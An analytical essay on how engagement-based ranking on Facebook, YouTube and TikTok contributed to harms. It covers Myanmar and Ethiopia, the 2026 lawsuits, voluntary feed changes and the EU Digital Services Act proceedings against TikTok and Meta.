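In 2012, fighting between Buddhists and Muslims in Rakhine State, where most Rohingya lived, forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. Facebook can only have played a small part, because few people in Myanmar were online. About 1% of the population had a phone in 2010, according to GZERO Media's *Digital Incitement*. According to MIT Technology Review, this changed around 2013, when the price of SIM cards dropped sharply and phone companies began offering free data for using Facebook. By August 2018 Facebook had 18 million users in Myanmar but no employees there, according to a Guardian article archived by News Sniffer.

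Facebook was warned about hate speech in Myanmar almost as soon as people there began using the site. Stecklow (2018), in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a Reuters investigation, traced the warnings back to November 2013, when a journalist on a fellowship at Stanford raised the problem with a Facebook vice-president. Activists and researchers later joined company staff in a private Facebook group, where they pointed out many faults in the system for reporting posts. In May 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology hub in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the site could play the role in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Madden later said that the warning "couldn’t have been presented to them more clearly".

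Facebook already banned violent or dehumanising speech about ethnic groups, but it had hardly anyone who could enforce the ban in Burmese. Until 2015 most of the people reviewing Burmese posts spoke English. Reuters found that in early 2015 two reviewers spoke Burmese.

Software could not make up for the missing staff. Most phones and websites in Myanmar used a local font system called Zawgyi instead of Unicode, the international standard that gives every letter a number. Zawgyi uses the same range of numbers but attaches some of them to different letter shapes. A program built for Unicode therefore reads a Zawgyi post as partly scrambled text and will miss the slurs or threats it is searching for. Automatic translation might have helped the English-speaking reviewers, but it was also poor. Stecklow found a post urging people to kill Muslims that Facebook had translated as "I shouldn’t have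 a rainbow in Myanmar."

Users could have filled some of the gap by reporting what they saw, but Facebook translated its reporting menus into Burmese only in late April and early May 2018. Until then, people had to use English menus to report threats written in Burmese.

The army took advantage of this. According to TRANSCEND Media Service, the New York Times reported in October 2018 that the military had spent years using Facebook to spread hate propaganda and false news. Soldiers ran pages that looked like news sites or celebrity fan pages, so followers did not know the military was behind them. Some of the propaganda was open. At the International Court of Justice, The Gambia's lawyers cited a Facebook video from August 2017 in which a soldier called the Rohingya animals and promised to clear their villages (Johnson (2026), in *Myanmar’s Rohingya People Called ‘Muslim Dogs’ Before Attacks,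 ICJ Hears*). That month the army began a campaign in which, by the court's account, it killed about 10,000 people and burned hundreds of villages.

Facebook's corrections came in 2018, under pressure from UN investigators, the press and the US Senate. In April Zuckerberg promised senators he would hire dozens more Burmese speakers. The Burmese reporting menus followed, and by August an outside team of 60 was reviewing Burmese posts, or one reviewer for every 300,000 users, according to AdNews' *Facebook 'losing the battle' to combat hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). Reuters still found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims, the vast majority of them online in early August. The corrections changed the reporting menu and improved the removal of posts, but did not change the ranking objective.

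### What the investigations concluded

In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, chairman of the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" there and that in Myanmar "social media is Facebook" (Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018)). The mission's report later that year was more guarded, calling the role of social media "significant" and Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate (Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018)). It also recommended an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real discrimination and violence. So the most authoritative inquiry left the causal question open, though news stories mostly repeated "determining".

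Facebook commissioned an assessment from the consultancy BSR, which kept editorial control. Facebook published it in November 2018, five years after the first warning, and agreed that before that year "we weren’t doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite violence (Columbia Journalism Review). BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* attributes the abuse to a minority of users, in a country where most people were still learning to judge what they read online. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the assessment "anodyne" and disputed press reports that treated it as a confession.

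All of this, like the Reuters investigation, is about Facebook hosting harmful content. In 2022, Amnesty International made the ranking of content its main charge. It concluded that Meta's algorithms "proactively amplified" content inciting violence against the Rohingya, and that the company had substantially contributed to the harm and owed the survivors a remedy (Amnesty International's *The social atrocity*). Meta had for years described Facebook as a neutral platform that malicious people misused, according to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022). More reviewers would be the remedy for misuse, but on Amnesty's account a company could hire thousands of them and its ranking could still promote the content they were trying to remove.

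### Did the ranking make the violence worse?

Amplification is the difference between how many people saw a post and how many would have seen it in a chronological feed. Suppose, as an invented example, that an army-run page has 500,000 followers. In a chronological feed, 40,000 of them would see a post calling the Rohingya invaders. If engagement-based ranking instead moves the post up because people comment on it, and shows it to the commenters' friends, 300,000 people see it. Hosting accounts for 40,000 of those views and ranking for the other 260,000.

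Nobody has published that calculation for a real post from Myanmar. Facebook (2018) has since updated its page on the BSR assessment to say that it preserved data in 2018 and has begun giving it to the UN body collecting evidence of crimes in Myanmar. If the data include records of who saw what, investigators could attempt the calculation.

The evidence for amplification is therefore indirect. Amnesty's account of the Ethiopian lawsuit cites a 2016 internal finding that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" (Amnesty International), but that finding was about extremism in general. Facebook's tests on civic and health posts showed that weakening one term in its ranking formula reduced false content, but that formula dates from January 2018, so it cannot have contributed to the 2017 expulsion.

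In Meta's 2020 election experiments, the algorithmic feed showed users less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did, but more uncivil content. The first result probably depended on software that could recognise bad sources and on fact-checkers who had rated them. Facebook had far less of either in Burmese, so its ranking there would have favoured angry comments in the same way, but without the filters. From the general evidence, I think ranking probably did spread hatred further, though by an unknown amount.

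It is harder still to establish whether greater reach led to more violence. The 2012 violence happened before most people in Myanmar had phones. According to LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026), the judges in The Hague held that decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocide. They inferred the intent to destroy the Rohingya partly from the military's hate speech, and Amos reports that claims about incitement by private actors did not fully persuade them. An army with that intent could have burned the villages without Facebook. But civilians also took part in the attacks, and years of propaganda may have made them more willing to join in or ignore the violence. Amnesty's claim that amplification substantially raised the risk of mass violence is easier to defend than a claim that it caused the expulsion.

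An experiment could not have settled Facebook's role in the genocide. A company can give randomly chosen users a different feed, but the genocide depended on orders from a few generals, whose decisions would be the same for both groups of users. The experiment could at most show that the feed changed users' opinions. Economists might compare districts that got mobile coverage early with those that got it late, as they did with American colleges that got Facebook at different times. But the army's campaign was concentrated in northern Rakhine, which leaves very few districts to compare.

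Still, Facebook did not need any of this evidence to act on the charge that it hosted calls to kill Muslims. These calls broke its own rules whatever their effect, so it could have removed them while the argument over causation continued.

### Why a company finds a harm in one country and misses it in another

A company notices a harm when its staff can read the posts, its software can sort them, and reporters or regulators press it to act. These conditions vary widely between countries. Facebook's user base outside the United States grew much faster than the attention the company paid to it. *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* (Kissane, 2023) reports that Facebook had 1.1 billion monthly users in June 2013, 198 million of them in the United States, and 3 billion in 2023, 270 million of them in the United States.

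The Facebook Files showed that only 13% of the 3.2 million hours Facebook spent dealing with misinformation in 2020 went to countries outside the United States. Just Security reports what is probably the same split as a budget, with 87% going to the United States and Canada. It adds that the countries Meta groups as "Rest of World", in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, had 638 million daily users. Even if those countries had received every hour spent outside the United States, they would have had about 2.3 seconds a year for each daily user, compared with about 44 seconds for each of the roughly 230 million people who used Facebook in the United States in 2020. The usual gap may be smaller, because 2020 included a US election, and the hours cover misinformation rather than hate speech.

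Global statistics can hide a problem in one country, even from a company that wants to find it. Myanmar's users were less than 1% of Facebook's 2.2 billion in 2018. Suppose that hateful posts make up 0.1% of what people see everywhere, and that in Myanmar the share rises tenfold to 1%. The worldwide figure would rise from 0.1% to about 0.107%, which would look like noise. If the software that detects hateful posts cannot read Burmese, the figure will not show even that increase.

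Facebook's record in Ethiopia suggests that it did not apply what it had learned in Myanmar widely enough. David Kaye, the UN's expert on free expression, visited Ethiopia nearly a year before war broke out in the Tigray region in November 2020. He urged social media companies to set up channels through which local groups could report dangerous posts quickly. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, writes that Facebook favoured "soft actions" over removing posts, to protect its figures for meaningful social interactions. If so, the metric that slowed corrections in the United States also slowed them in Ethiopia as it neared civil war. Meta says that it invests heavily in moderation and works with local partners, but some of its Ethiopian partners complained that it was complacent about their reports.

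In October 2021, Facebook posts identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the rebels. Three weeks later, gunmen followed him home from his university and shot him dead. His son Abrham Meareg says that he repeatedly asked Facebook to take the posts down and that it did nothing, as the Guardian reports in *What could Meta’s US settlement mean around the world* (2026). The case had a named target, a date and a complaint, which make a failure easy to trace, but by the son's account Facebook's complaint system still did not work.

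Corrections made by adding staff are also easy to undo. Ashley Kinseth's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (New Mandala, November 2026) said that hate speech like that before the 2017 violence was surging in the Southeast Asian countries where Rohingya refugees now live, and that social media companies had scaled back moderation. Over a year of monitoring in Myanmar, Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) counted 232 Facebook posts that it classed as actionable hate speech. That is a minimum, because the monitors cannot have seen everything.

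### The lawsuits in 2026

A Rohingya refugee sued Meta in California in 2021, and another refugee later joined the case. They asked for at least $150 billion on behalf of all Rohingya in their position, and argued that a ranking system Facebook introduced in 2009 rewarded people for posting hatred. A district court dismissed the case as too late. Context's *Courts push back on Meta’s legal strategy* describes the two-year limit on personal injury claims as strict. Counted from the expulsion, that limit ran out in August 2019, two years before Haugen's documents first gave outsiders a good view of how Facebook's ranking worked. When a harm takes a long time to detect, a short time limit can end a case before the evidence for it exists.

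On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects online companies from claims that treat them as the publisher of what their users post. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the judges held that matching users with content is itself publishing, so the law covers amplification as well as hosting. All three judges also wrote or joined opinions saying that their court's earlier decisions had stretched Section 230 too far, and two of them asked the full court to reconsider how the law applies to recommendations. In June Meta was opposing a request for a rehearing (Curley (2026), in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

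The plaintiffs lost their best-documented complaint, about Facebook's English-only menus, on procedural grounds. A 2025 decision by the same court had allowed some claims about defective reporting tools, but the plaintiffs had mentioned the menus only once in their opening brief, and the judges ruled that they had forfeited the point. Because the case ended before trial, the court assumed the allegations were true and never examined evidence about the ranking.

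Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty legal adviser whom Facebook posts had also falsely accused, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022 with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group. Meta argued that it could not be sued there, but on 3 April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case. By August 2026 the court had still not heard it, and had scheduled a hearing for 12 November on Meta's objections to new evidence. Meta's $18 billion settlement with American states over teenagers does not provide anything for the Ethiopians.

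The High Court found it had jurisdiction because a centre in Nairobi was reviewing Facebook posts when the case began. Meta told the judges that its contractor stopped that work three months later. The ruling gives a company that wants to stay out of a country's courts one more reason not to put reviewers there.

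## What have platforms changed without a legal order?

The lawsuits over Myanmar and Ethiopia have not yet changed how Facebook ranks posts. But Meta and YouTube have changed their products many times without an order from a court or regulator. If market pressure were enough to correct a harmful feed, companies would lose users or advertisers, fix the feed and keep the fix.

| Change | Date | Main pressure | What it altered | Measured effect |
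|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube recommends fewer "borderline" videos | January 2019 | Press reports | Ranking | Watch time from such recommendations down 70% in the US (YouTube's own figure) |
| Facebook's emergency election measures | Around November 2020 | Fear of unrest after a contested vote | Ranking, for some months | Untrustworthy sources' share of news views down about 24% |
| Facebook shows less news and politics | February 2021 to January 2025 | Capitol riot, user surveys, threat of regulation | Ranking | Reactions to news posts down about 78% |
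| Instagram's Teen Accounts | September 2024 | State lawsuits and bills in Congress | Features | – |
| Meta replaces American fact-checkers with Community Notes | January 2025 | Donald Trump's election | Ranking and a feature | Notes on 3% of a sample of debunked Instagram posts |

Politicians or the press influenced every change listed, and users' own wishes clearly mattered in only one. Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which made teenagers' accounts private by default and restricted who could message them, while dozens of states were suing it. The change did not end those suits, and Meta accepted much stricter limits on teenagers' use in its 2026 settlement.

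### Press reports, an election and a riot

YouTube acted after BuzzFeed News and The Atlantic traced how its recommendations led from harmless clips to conspiracy videos, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Tries To Reduce Spread of 'Borderline Content,' Misinformation* (2019). YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) reports more than 30 adjustments that year and a 70% drop in the time people spent watching borderline videos through recommendations.

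The 70% figure counts only viewing that came from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to, and YouTube decided which videos were borderline. If, to take an invented example, such recommendations had supplied 40 of every 100 hours people spent on these videos, a 70% cut would remove 28 of those hours, and total viewing of borderline videos would fall by only 28%. YouTube also gave up little viewing by making the change, since YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* puts borderline videos at a fraction of 1% of American viewing.

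Facebook took a stronger emergency measure a few days after the November 2020 election, when staff told Mark Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were spreading fast. He agreed to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score that Facebook assigned to publishers. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reported that CNN and NPR became more visible and hyperpartisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less so. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. That December, Facebook removed the extra weight, which a spokesman called a temporary change, according to Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*.

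Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, defended the company's handling of the measures, writing that Facebook had designed them for spikes in activity and had kept many of them until the inauguration. There is a reasonable case for lifting them, because a company that permanently ranks publishers by a secret score has a great deal of power over the press. But some employees say Facebook dropped the measures for the sake of growth. Outsiders can't check this because, as Bagchi and colleagues point out, the public does not know when most of the 63 measures began and ended or what each one did.

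In February 2021, after the riot at the Capitol, Facebook began testing a feed with less news and politics, and by July 2022 it had applied the change worldwide. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) measured the result using 5.2 million posts from 40 American news organisations. Average reactions to these posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024. Over the same period, reactions rose on 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of Walmart and the National Football League.

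Talaga and colleagues found that the outlets kept posting at a generally stable rate throughout, and that the number of visitors to some of the outlets' own websites also held steady. Ranking is therefore by far the most likely explanation for the lost reactions. However, the comparison with Walmart probably exaggerates the effect, because other posts took the space that news lost in the feed.

Within about three years, Facebook transformed what its users saw without a court order, but it did so by demoting a whole subject. Low-quality outlets lost the most, and good newspapers also lost heavily.

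### The reversal of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and stop demoting political content. It also loosened its hate speech rules, and Zuckerberg named "recent elections" as a catalyst, according to *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025). Meta said it had strayed from its commitment to free expression. *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025) described the company as repositioning itself for the new presidency.

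Fact-checking had also begun under political pressure, after the revelations of Russian activity around the 2016 election. In an NPR interview carried by WGBH (2025), the reporter Shannon Bond said that Zuckerberg "consistently reacts to pressure from the public and from people in power". If she is right, a voluntary correction lasts only as long as the pressure for it, and the next government may push for its reversal.

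Reactions to news then recovered quickly. Talaga and colleagues estimate that the average rose from 633 to 1,193 per post, but only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. News events may explain part of the recovery. The researchers' best estimate is that the rise began in early December, a month before the announcement, and their data end in mid-February 2025, when Trump's first weeks in office were making a lot of news.

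Meta replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system it copied from X. Volunteers write notes on posts and rate one another's notes, and a note appears only if enough people who usually disagree find it helpful. Facebook used to demote posts that professional fact-checkers rated false. A note does not lead to demotion, so the switch removed a correction to the ranking.

Meta's Community Notes produces many notes, but often not on the posts that professional fact-checkers consider false. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked in the United States since April 2025. Only 3.0% carried a note, compared with 20.5% of the posts AFP had checked on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under its old fact-checking programme, and that the new system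 needs time to mature.

X's older system, Community Notes, failed to flag 93.1% of a set of false claims about the 2026 midterm elections, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites (The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026)).

One clear advantage of the new system is that volunteers can add notes to politicians' false posts, which Meta used to forbid fact-checkers from flagging. In the month before the midterms, Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 published notes, a quarter of them about American politics. Some corrected politicians, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context.

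Nobody outside Meta can evaluate the programme properly yet. The company told its Oversight Board, a body it set up to review its content decisions, that it would publish data comparable to X's. By November 2026 it had published only a daily list of notes, yet it was testing the system in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for fact-checkers there. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* had already raised serious doubts about whether slow and scarce notes could deal with harmful misinformation.

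### When quality pays

Companies sometimes improve a feed for business reasons. Some years before 2019, YouTube's viewers complained about videos with misleading titles, which attracted clicks and then disappointed people. YouTube responded by changing its ranking objective from views to satisfaction, using likes, dislikes, surveys and "time well spent". It had a commercial reason to do this, because disappointed viewers may not come back. Facebook had a similar motive for its 2018 ranking change, accepting less time on the site in the hope that people would keep returning.

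Advertisers have an interest in quality too, because few brands want to appear beside abuse. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies, including Unilever and Verizon, stopped buying advertisements on Facebook as part of the Stop Hate for Profit campaign. As the boycott gathered support in late June, Facebook widened its ban on hateful advertisements and promised to label posts that broke its rules but stayed up because they were newsworthy. Neither step changed the ranking objective. Facebook's revenue still grew by about a fifth that year, because it had millions of smaller advertisers. Brands also worry mainly about what appears next to their advertisements, and a platform can address that by moving the advertisement and leaving the post where it was.

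In an internal experiment reported by Roose and colleagues in 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. Its engineers trained a model to predict those ratings and demoted posts likely to be rated bad. Users saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The team then tested a weaker version, which demoted more posts by a smaller amount. It left more of the objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce use, and Facebook approved it.

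A company spokesman said that Facebook never makes a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. That may be true, and the new feed was still better than the old one. But users' judgements had supported the stronger version, and Facebook decided how much of it to keep based on the number of visits.

### The cost of acting alone

Advertising revenue depends heavily on the time people spend on a platform, and some of the time that one company gives up goes to its competitors. In Meta's 2020 experiments, people given a chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. In a hypothetical example, two companies each earn $100 million a month. If only one adopts a calmer ranking, it loses $4 million to the rival as users spend more time there and another $2 million because people use their phones less. If both adopt it, the shifts between them cancel out and each loses $2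 million. The table gives the first company's monthly revenue in millions.

| | Rival keeps its ranking | Rival adopts the calmer one |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its ranking | 100 | 104 |
| Company adopts the calmer one | 94 | 98 |

The company earns $6 million more by keeping its old ranking, whatever its rival does. A rule binding both companies would cost it $2 million, compared with $6 million for changing alone, which may help explain why Meta called on its competitors to match the limits it accepted in its settlement. However, neither company would choose the rule over the status quo, because both would earn less. The example also assumes a calmer feed reduces use, but the independent experiments found that one such ranking increased use on X.

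### Why users stay

Users might still discipline a company by leaving. An experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, mentioned earlier in connection with mental health, suggests why many don't. In 2023 the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and two colleagues asked students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A student might later receive a randomly chosen offer, which would go ahead only if it was at least the amount they had named, so exaggerating could only make them miss an offer they would have wanted.

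The researchers then asked about a situation in which every participating student at the university would deactivate. They told students that this would happen only if the study recruited two-thirds of the university. The table uses the average figures for current users from *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

| What the student is asked to accept | TikTok | Instagram |
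|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| Leaving when the others are also asked to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Everyone leaving, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first and last rows seem contradictory, but they compare TikTok with different alternatives. Write A for being on TikTok while others are on it, B for being off it while others are on it, and C for a campus where nobody is on it:

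- A − B = $55, so using TikTok beats being the only one without it.
- A − C = −$24, so using TikTok is worse than nobody having it.
- C − B = $55 + $24 = $79.

Students value being off TikTok $79 more when their classmates are off it too. The difference for Instagram is $53. These amounts are the cost of being left out. Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a "product market trap", meaning that people use a product because others do, although they would prefer it not to exist. Among Instagram users who felt this way, 76% gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

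The trap also undermines the comforting reading of retention tests, that people who keep using a platform must like it. A student who opens Instagram every day for fear of being left out looks like a satisfied customer in the company's data. So revealed preference, the theory behind engagement-based ranking, fails here even if the student is rational and has no trouble with self-control.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) report in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that students put the chance of the campus-wide Instagram shutdown at about 45%, so some may have answered without expecting to live with the consequences. Reassuringly, students who considered the shutdown more likely also placed a higher value on it. Students also wanted to keep navigation apps, which suggests they were not just expressing a general dislike of phones.

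The Instagram figure is small, and 54% of its users did not value its existence negatively. Although 60% of TikTok users valued a campus-wide break, only 33% said they would prefer a world without the app, so wanting a month off together is evidently different from wanting it abolished. Older adults, with fewer friends in one place, may feel much less trapped, and the study did not include younger teenagers. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

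If the trap is real, more competition may do little to help. A company can gain users by making life worse for non-users as well as by improving its product. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without an account. They also doubt that splitting the market into more platforms would by itself free anyone, since students might feel obliged to keep up with several apps.

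## What have the EU's systemic-risk rules changed?

A law that binds all the large platforms at once would spare a company the disadvantage of adopting a calmer feed alone. The most ambitious attempt so far is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which also gives researchers a right to platforms' data. It has made platforms assess the risks of their recommenders every year and offer users an alternative feed, and it led TikTok to withdraw one feature. But by early December 2026 the European Commission had not yet made any social media company change how its main feed ranks posts.

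### The yearly cycle

The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has 170 million, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). Every year each of these companies has to take four steps:

1. Under Article 34, it assesses the "systemic risks" of its service. These include the spread of illegal content and any actual or foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors or people's mental well-being. It must consider how its recommender affects these risks, and must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical impact on them before launching it.
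2. Under Article 35, it takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. Changing the recommender is one of the measures the law suggests.
3. Under Article 37, it pays an independent auditor to check whether it has met its duties.
4. Under Article 42, it publishes the assessment, the measures and the audit within three months of receiving the auditor's report. It may leave out confidential material.

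The Commission supervises compliance with these duties. If it suspects a breach, it opens proceedings, gathers evidence and sends the company preliminary findings, which the company can contest. In its final decision, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission has to show that a harm was foreseeable and that the company failed to assess it properly or do enough about it. It doesn't have to prove that feeds make teenagers depressed, so this standard suits diffuse harm much better than a rule that requires proof of harm before regulators can act.

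The public still sees the assessments late. The first platforms' assessments were due at the end of August 2023, but most people could not read them until November 2024, after the auditors had finished.

### A feed without profiling

Article 38 requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, which is the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. This duty has applied to the first large platforms since August 2023 and is the only part of the law that has directly changed the feeds platforms offer.

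A feed without profiling can still rank by engagement. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so everyone's likes and viewing time decide what each person sees. That probably makes a sad user less likely to see a stream of videos about sadness, but the feed still promotes whatever attracts the most attention.

Users also have to choose the alternative, and many won't. Most participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X had been using the default algorithmic tab, even though the chronological one was a single tap away. Facebook and Instagram also kept returning Dutch users to the profiled feed. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feed easy to find and to remember the user's choice. Meta said it would appeal. Neither the option nor the order changed the default ranking.

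### How TikTok assessed its own feed

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, part of the yearly cycle, dealt with "Concentrated Content", the company's term for repeated videos on one theme. TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see and that recommenders may contribute to extended use. It also accepts that repeatedly watching videos on one theme may harm well-being, even if every video follows the rules.

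TikTok identified the risk, which is more than Facebook did in public before the 2021 leaks. The problem is that it gave a single set of ratings to a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also covers dangerous challenges and social comparison. It rated severity as medium-high, probability as likely, and the risk remaining after its safeguards as medium. For adults, it attributed the risk to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", which puts much of the responsibility on the user.

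Isola found little information about what TikTok shows people after they watch a first video on a sensitive theme. The assessment does not establish how often similar videos follow, whether they become more extreme or whether they keep people watching longer. TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", software that breaks up runs of similar videos, but the company does not disclose how much repetition it allows.

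TikTok based the medium rating partly on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those figures don't cover the videos that dispersion deals with, which don't break the rules. If a girl watches 200 videos in an evening and 60 are permitted videos about loneliness, the removal figures won't include any of the 60.

A better measure would compare users with and without dispersion. For example, a study could take 1,000 teenagers in each group who have just watched a video about loneliness and count how many get more than 20 such videos among their next 100.

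| Group | Got more than 20 similar videos | Rule-breaking videos removed, per 1,000 uploaded |
|---|---|---|
| Without dispersion | 300 | 5 |
| With dispersion | 120 | 5 |

The first column shows that dispersion helps but still fails 120 teenagers. The second column would not change if TikTok switched dispersion off.

TikTok may already have the data for such a comparison. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, of the death of Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review found that he was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Companies need control groups to learn whether a safeguard works, but if TikTok had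 one, it could have reported the results.

Other assessments have similar gaps. The Commission called Meta's assessment of the risk of having under-13s on its platforms "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because the company had not adequately considered outside evidence on how many there were. The shopping site Temu relied on general information about online retail and did not examine whether its own recommender promoted illegal products. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, concludes that platforms "cannot mark their own homework" (Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*).

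Assessing a risk every year doesn't necessarily reduce it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that the risk from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. Scams are a much easier harm to detect than depression, since victims know they have lost money.

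### The proceedings against TikTok

The Commission opened its main case against TikTok on 19 February 2024. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the case covered addictive design, the rabbit hole effect and minors who misstate their age, among other things.

A smaller case was resolved much faster. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app, in France and Spain. Adults earned points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as vouchers. The Commission objected that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction before the launch, and threatened to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended it within days, and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

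The correction took 105 days from the opening of the case and is the DSA's best support for the early-correction claim. The feature was new, few people depended on it, and the Commission could object to the missing assessment without proving that anyone had become addicted. None of this is true of the "For You" feed, TikTok's main product.

The Commission issued its first preliminary findings on the feed's design on 6 February 2026, concluding that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommender could harm users. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. Users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools, and its parental controls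 required time and skill from parents.

The Commission wanted TikTok to change the "basic design" of the service, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender. TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

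TikTok has some grounds to dispute the science. The Commission cites research indicating that constant rewards may lead to compulsive behaviour, but studies of adolescents rarely isolate features such as autoplay. The complaint about night-time use is harder to dispute, because TikTok has the data for its own users and, according to the Commission, ignored it.

In July the Commission added findings on minors' accounts, including a request that TikTok stop recommending minors' videos to other people through "For You" (European Commission, *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026).

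The preliminary findings of 6 November 2026 concerned TikTok's ranking itself. The more someone interacts with a type of video, the more similar videos TikTok recommends, which the Commission considers harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Officials told journalists that, as far as they knew, no regulator had taken such action against a major platform's engagement-based ranking before.

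Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day". They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. An official told Martin that investigators "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", since they could test what it recommended.

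This result is encouraging for anyone trying to regulate a system too complicated to understand. Outsiders can't easily judge it, though, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok, which can see the evidence, says the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate".

The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences and to stop relying on viewing time (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). This correction to the ranking objective would help a teenager who lingers on upsetting videos without wanting more of them, but it would do much less for one who follows dieting accounts and likes every post. Nobody has published a trial of such a change on teenagers, so the Commission would be ordering a plausible remedy with little direct evidence that it works.

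Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues for binding rules on design instead of quick fixes, and notes that the European Commission's preliminary findings closely match Amnesty International's research. Amnesty published its first study of TikTok's rabbit holes in November 2023, but the Commission took three more years to reach those findings.

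### Meta, X and the online shops

The Commission's cases against Meta have not reached a final decision either. On 10 July 2026 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram were addictive by design, and it demanded that they dismantle the features responsible (Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026)). The following month American states won Meta's agreement to restrict teenagers' use in the United States. A Commission spokesman said it was "now up to the company" to make the same commitments in Europe (The Brussels Times' *EU says Meta should step up teen protection following historic US fine* (2026)). By then the EU's investigation had been open for more than two years.

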